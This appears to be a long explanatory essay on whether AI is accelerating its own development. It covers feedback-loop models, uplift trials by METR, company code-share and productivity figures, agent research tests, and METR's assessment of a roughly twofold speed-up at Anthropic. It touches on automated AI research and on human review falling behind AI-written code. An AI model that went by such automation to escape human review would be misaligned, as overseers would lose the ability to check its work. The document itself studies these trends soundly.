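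The feedback seems substantial but is probably still below the threshold, though the data can't rule out that it is above it. Better data would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly each is growing. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity.

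### Do experiments need too many chips?

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method needs computing power to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers sharing that computing power might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

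This lowers *s* in the equation. Suppose AI does all the thinking, but doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips increases research output by only 41%. Then *s* is 0.5, and *r* has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Even with the λ and β from Whitfill, which give an *r* of 1.4, the loop strength would be only 0.7. If extra thinking without extra experiments were useless, *s* would fall to zero and feedback on fixed hardware would stop.

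Chips could be a bottleneck in another way, because some improvements help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this pattern is inherent to scaling, new ideas would soon stop helping a company that stopped adding chips.

But the pattern may just reflect what researchers were looking for. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, so researchers had good reason to seek methods that work at large scale rather than ones that suit a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility in their appendix. AI researchers short of chips would have different incentives. They might also choose experiments more carefully, and more efficient software could let them run more experiments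 on the same hardware.

The evidence doesn't settle how much a shortage of chips would limit a cascade. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI companies, using changes in their relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. The most direct test would be to give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option, which Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Until there are better answers, it would be rash to assume either that a million AI researchers could do the work of a million people who each had their own supply of chips, or that the shortage must stop a cascade before it has large effects.

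The number of chips can also grow. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. This is a feedback loop too, so progress from spending is harder to separate from progress from AI. But most of the money so far has come from investors, not customers. Each round of the loop also has to wait for new chips and buildings, so Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the loop through software.

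### Four curves an observer might see

Suppose *A* has been rising by 20% with each generation of models, and the newest generation brings 40%. The gain could be the start of any of these four curves. The figures, which are invented, give the percentage increase in each generation:

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lasting faster rate | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
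| Rate that keeps rising | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Rise that fades | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

A one-off jump might come from a single good idea, or from a program like Yudkowsky's compiler that improves itself once and then can't improve itself further. The software stays better, but the next improvement is no easier.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress could come from a larger budget or from real feedback that is too weak to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop is 0.5, each gain produces another half its size, so every doubling from outside investment eventually becomes two doublings. The feedback would double the rate of progress, but the investment would still be driving it. This may be why Hanson saw many loops but little acceleration. Such a change could still be harmful, since, as Ord points out, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress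 every year.

Cunningham and colleagues call a rise that fades a "growth spurt", and they think AI is very likely to cause some. AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with work like designing a new kind of model. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million, and each generation of AI halves the cost of only the first. The total falls from $100 million to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then about $56 million. Efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%. Efficiency can never more than double, because the second part still costs $50 million.

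Only a rate that keeps rising indicates a self-sustaining cascade. In the table, that curve matches the other three in the second generation and still matches the fading rise in the third. The two first differ in the fourth generation, and errors in real measurements could easily hide the difference for longer. With a new generation every six months, telling a cascade from a growth spurt would take at least a year after the first unusual gain, and probably two years or more. Even then, the observer would know only that the cascade had sustained itself so far.

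The choice of scale can also create or hide acceleration. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, as Ord notes, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Similarly, a steady gain in points on the Epoch index corresponds to steady exponential growth in efficiency. A time horizon could even become infinite just because a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Analysts should therefore choose the scale before they look at the data, and doublings of *A* would be a natural choice given the equation.

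A rising rate of progress is also weak evidence of a cascade if the inputs have been growing at an increasing rate. If a company's spending on research doubles one year, triples the next and quadruples in the third, progress can accelerate with no help from AI. To attribute the acceleration to feedback, an observer has to estimate how much of it would have happened if the AI tools had not improved, which requires knowing how much those tools contribute to research.

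## How much does AI help the people who build it?

AI was clearly helping AI researchers by 2026, but probably by much less than the largest published numbers. Most of those numbers come from the companies that build the models. Outsiders have usually found smaller effects, though often at other workplaces or with older models. The results also measure different things, such as how much code AI writes, how fast people think they work, how much they finish, and what an AI can do alone. Only some of these are very useful for estimating uplift, meaning how much faster or more productive AI makes work.

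### Shares of code written by AI

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code accepted into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this a low estimate because its tracking misses some of Claude's work. Its leaders have said 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

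Both companies measured themselves. Such results depend heavily on what is counted, as an outsider's doubts about an earlier claim show. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later that year reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it had not.

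Outsiders can count AI-written code themselves only where the code is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for traces of AI tools in pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The share containing AI-written code is probably higher, since developers can paste it in without leaving a trace. This count can't confirm what happens inside Anthropic.

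Even an accurate share of code says little about speed. The reason is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a computer program gains from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours. It can never go more than five times faster.

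This example overstates the speed-up because it treats 80% of the code as 80% of the work. If researchers spend only half their time coding, and AI makes 80% of the coding ten times faster, 100 hours of work take 64, a speed-up of about 1.6. The assumed factor of ten may also be wrong. An engineer who spends an hour correcting AI-generated code that would have taken an hour to type saves no time, but the company can still count the code as AI-written. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code.

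### Self-reports and METR's 2025 trial

The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate was the median answer in a March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have considered the question carefully.

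METR's (2026) outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that the staff's own estimate reached twelvefold later in the year, and that METR credited AI with almost all of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

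METR's doubts about calibration go back to a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each job. The 246 jobs averaged two hours each.

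The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

These programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the jobs took (around 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that AI helped less because the programmers knew their projects so well and the projects were so large.

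The trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, since most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but it is still useful as a test of self-reports. The programmers believed AI cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. Their tasks actually took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would really be about 2.7-fold. Their greater practice with the tools might make their estimates more accurate, though judging their own company's product might make them less so.

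### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
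| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the raw results don't establish that AI sped anyone up. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than these results show, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so those tenfold speed-ups never entered the data. Another participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

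Timing the work had also become difficult. A programmer might start an AI agent on one task and do something else while it ran, or run several agents at once, which made it unclear how many hours belonged to each task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outsider's reanalysis of the data, found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%. The programmers' expectations therefore had some predictive value, and they tended to withhold tasks on which they expected larger gains. No reanalysis can measure the speed-up on those withheld tasks, because they are missing from the data.

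According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That seems likely, but the conclusion depends heavily on METR's interviews and its reasoning about the missing tasks. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, but then anyone unwilling to give up AI would have even more reason not to take part.

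### Measuring output at a software company

Researchers who use a company's records don't have to persuade people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. It gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

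The company roughly met the target after ten months. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and subtracted changes that also affected their coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the company's April level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

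Even the 1.46 figure depends on the method. When He and colleagues compared developers only with people who had not yet started using AI, the average gain after adoption was about 14% by one method and 18% by another, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The study did not assign AI use at random, so developers may also have used AI more because they were having a productive spell.

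The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the additional code was valuable.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. That share is even higher than the one Anthropic reports, yet the gain per developer was only about 50%. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the result could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older codebases fits METR's 2025 trial, which used old and complicated projects.

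Some of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers undid changes at about the same rate as before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but problems that take years to appear would not show up in a study this short.

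### From eight times the code to research progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, tried to work out what the increase implies about research.

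In his simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing. This assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before they had AI. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

An eightfold increase in code suggests that at least some of the extra code is useful, provided people spend their time sensibly. Kwa argues that researchers would have had little reason to produce so much if it were nearly useless without more thinking to go with it. In the extreme case, each piece of code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and then became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code.

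Counting lines of code may overstate how much AI helps. Code is more fun to produce when AI does the typing, and Kwa gives examples of "barely useful" programs that his colleagues would never have written by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that AI-assisted code was 1.83 times as long. Correcting for that, and for AI being less helpful with the most important code, lowers the gain to about 1.8 to 2.1 times. His overall estimate is around 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

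Kwa accounts for the computing power that experiments need with a formula in which overall speed rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain in productivity then makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. The 1.8 figure would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Judging the strength of a self-feeding loop requires this kind of estimate, but neither input is well established. Kwa had to guess how researchers divide their time, and the exponent is another researcher's suggestion.

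### Speed-ups on fixed research tasks

Some of the largest numbers come from tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make some code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

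Comparing the models is useful because they all started from the same code. But the finished program running 52 times faster doesn't mean that researchers get 52 times as much done. Anthropic warns that the number depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not predict the speed-up of real training. If work of this kind took up 10% of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would make the researcher only 11% faster overall.

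A harder task tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

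Anthropic has also tried to test judgement by having its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. This sample favoured the models, because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore be able to catch some human mistakes before they can be trusted to direct research.

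All three results come from Anthropic. The speed test would be one of the easier ones to check, because an outside group could run it on its own code and compare models without access to Anthropic's systems.

### How much research does AI do by itself?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research went, because a company could let Claude lead many projects that its staff would have considered too unimportant to start.

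On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff.

The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

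OpenAI's success rates are more informative. Its agents' success rate on researchers' tasks, as judged by an AI classifier, generally improved between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

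### An independent test on unpublished research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research where they had no score to improve. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. They had to write a paper worthy of the conference, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

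The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas similar to the original authors', then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would work, which a grader called "a huge leap".

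The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. One of these, a copy of the model acting as a referee, never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some had co-written the study. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result might already be different. The study is still better evidence about open-ended research than anything the companies have published about themselves, because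 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose the questions or graded the answers.

OpenAI's claim is compatible with these rejections, since an intern who does well-defined tasks may be unable to plan a study. The effect on AI progress depends on how much of it requires the kind of research the agents failed at. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at leading companies is like this. If choosing directions and judging results takes 10% of researchers' time, automating everything else could make them at most ten times faster. If it takes 40%, the limit is two and a half times. Anthropic supposes that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work but gives no measurement.

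## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and by late 2026 AI's help was probably the main reason. The best evidence for both claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Uplift studies start with researchers' extra output and try to work out how much it improves the models. METR instead estimated how much faster the models' scores were rising, then looked for the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the speed-up and can hardly check its cause.

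### What METR examined

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, the computing power used for training, and staff's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

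The scores included those of models that Anthropic had not released. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so public scores lag behind progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR saw their scores, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

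METR had thought a large speed-up unlikely because progress depends heavily on growth in computing power and other inputs have diminishing returns, according to its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

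After seeing the data, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, and they disagreed among themselves.

### Estimating a change of slope

The scores came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's best models gain about the same number of points every year, their scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against time, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. One simple way to look for a speed-up is to fit a line that may bend at a chosen date:

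score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

Here *t* is time in years and *t*₀ is the date of the bend. Before that date the last term is zero, so the score rises by *b* points a year. Afterwards it rises by *b* + *c* points a year, so the rate changes by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/*b*. If *b* is 15 and *c* is 14, the factor is 29/15, or about 1.9.

The real figures seem close to these. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's chart and cites a recent trend of 29 points a year. METR estimates a speedup factor of 1.9, which would put the earlier trend at about 15 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks over the past year appears to equal its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

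The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which seems to establish that there was some speed-up. But when METR analysed the scores in other ways, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would hardly be noticeable. A confidence interval usually covers the uncertainty from random scatter under one method, but not the uncertainty from the choice of method. That choice matters a lot here because there is only one year of models after the bend.

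With models from all developers included, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is an error. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could distort the comparison. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, so 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

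The estimate has also risen with newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

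### A single step at Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models that it might account for the speed-up by itself. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power for this model than its usual trend would predict, since Mythos reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returned to trend. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

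A single jump can easily look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months. The underlying trend stays at 15 points a year, but a one-off advance gives the third model 8 extra points, which later models keep.

| Months after the bend | Gain on the old trend | Gain with the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
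| 9 | 11.25 | 19.25 |
| 12 | 15 | 23 |

Only one model had an unusual score, but the best-fit straight line through the last column rises by 24.6 points a year, so an analyst would report that progress had become 1.6 times as fast.

Later models can show whether progress jumped once or sped up, because scores return to their old rate of increase after a single jump but keep pulling away from the old trend after a change of slope. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump could explain the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay's refits support a mix of the two. A jump at Mythos Preview fits the data well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope begins ten weeks later. On these figures, a jump explains some of the 1.9-fold increase, but a considerable speed-up remains.

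There is still little data. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects they are variants of those models, so they may add little independent information. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise. The strongest evidence against the single step comes from the scores of models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

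### Computing power, hiring and data

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computing power, the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause. More computing power still improves the models, but it can explain faster progress only if its own growth has accelerated. METR's view is hard to reconcile with a large jump at Mythos Preview, unless, as dprkay suggests, Mythos was on Anthropic's long-term trend in computing power and the Opus models released around it were below that trend.

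The finding covers only the computing power used for training. Companies also use computing power for experiments, and faster growth in that supply could speed up research without any help from AI. A shift of resources from safety to capabilities could also have raised the pace, though there is no public evidence that this happened. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

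Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. According to dprkay, one of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but steady growth would have supported the old rate of progress too. To explain a speed-up, Anthropic would have to be hiring faster than before or hiring much better people. METR had the headcount data but didn't state in its public summary how much of the speed-up headcount growth could explain.

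There is even less public evidence on data. METR found no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but that forecast doesn't establish what caused past progress. The cause may also be hard to classify, because outside companies build some of the practice tasks on which models train, and as dprkay points out, those companies get access to better models too. If they use AI to make more and better tasks, Anthropic might see the result as an improvement in data, even though AI caused it.

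At least one Anthropic researcher favored an explanation based on a non-AI factor, but the public can't examine it because the factor is redacted. METR quotes "Anthropic researcher L" as saying "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

### The public index and a training method that arrived late

The most interesting rival explanation draws on public benchmark scores. nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the best scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024. The source, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is a page of comments begun that year and still active after METR's assessment came out. The scores began rising faster when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nobody credited AI agents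 with this earlier speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough.

The 2024 speed-up came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models stayed on their earlier trend until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. This change is visible in the public index without including any internal models. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, AI's help with research would be only a minor cause of the speed-up.

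This explanation is simple, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It could also help explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other companies' models are included, since OpenAI was already moving fast before October 2025. But it gives no particular reason to expect progress to accelerate again, so a further rise in Anthropic's rate without another new training method would count against it.

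Tracking each company separately also avoids mistaking a shift in market share or leadership for acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Even if neither company sped up, the total would grow faster each year as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The best score on an index can likewise start rising faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

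### Why METR's time horizons can't settle it

METR's time horizons also suggest an earlier speed-up. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours of skilled human work, so one chart can include models that are years apart. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. That is a change from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year, so on this scale, too, progress became about twice as fast. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending.

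The time horizons no longer work well enough for the best models to be a useful check on Anthropic's later speed-up. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the model usually fails. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate its horizon beyond them, and one lucky success on a long task can move the estimate by hours.

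This was already a problem for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 27 minutes. Later models did better, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since timing a person on a 40-hour task takes a full week of a specialist's work. The test therefore stopped being informative just when people most wanted to know whether progress was speeding up.

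### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI and calls this figure very uncertain. The 80% refers to the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not to the whole rate. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that help the rate would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

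Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because making individuals more productive doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

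Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how to make such claims concrete. It interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose AI altogether if all its technical staff could work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its author thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would mean doing more than a week of ordinary work in half a day.

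People may also mean speed when they talk about productivity. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use at work, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Faster work can add little value if, for example, it produces charts that nobody needs.

Still, the benchmark scores don't prove the polls wrong. In Kwa's formula, research speeds up less than researchers do because experiments need computing power, so a twelvefold gain for researchers would make research about 3.9 times as fast. If research accounts for only half of progress, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. But staff had only just received the model in question, so it could hardly have influenced most of the models on METR's chart.

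The researchers METR interviewed gave a more modest picture. They said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though some saw "signs of life". METR combined such accounts with internal data to reach its 80% figure. It did not run an experiment in which some teams worked without AI, so the figure is an informed judgement and could be far off.

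The timing makes the cause harder to identify. The faster trend begins in October 2025, but METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first and that AI's contribution has grown since. Either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, keeping the total rate of progress steady throughout the year, or the total rate rose. dprkay leans towards a rising rate and suspects that progress for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before and only recently reached double.

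### Anthropic's redactions and response

Readers have to take much of this on trust, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The material METR saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

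METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but they don't help an outsider judge whether the 80% figure should have been 40%.

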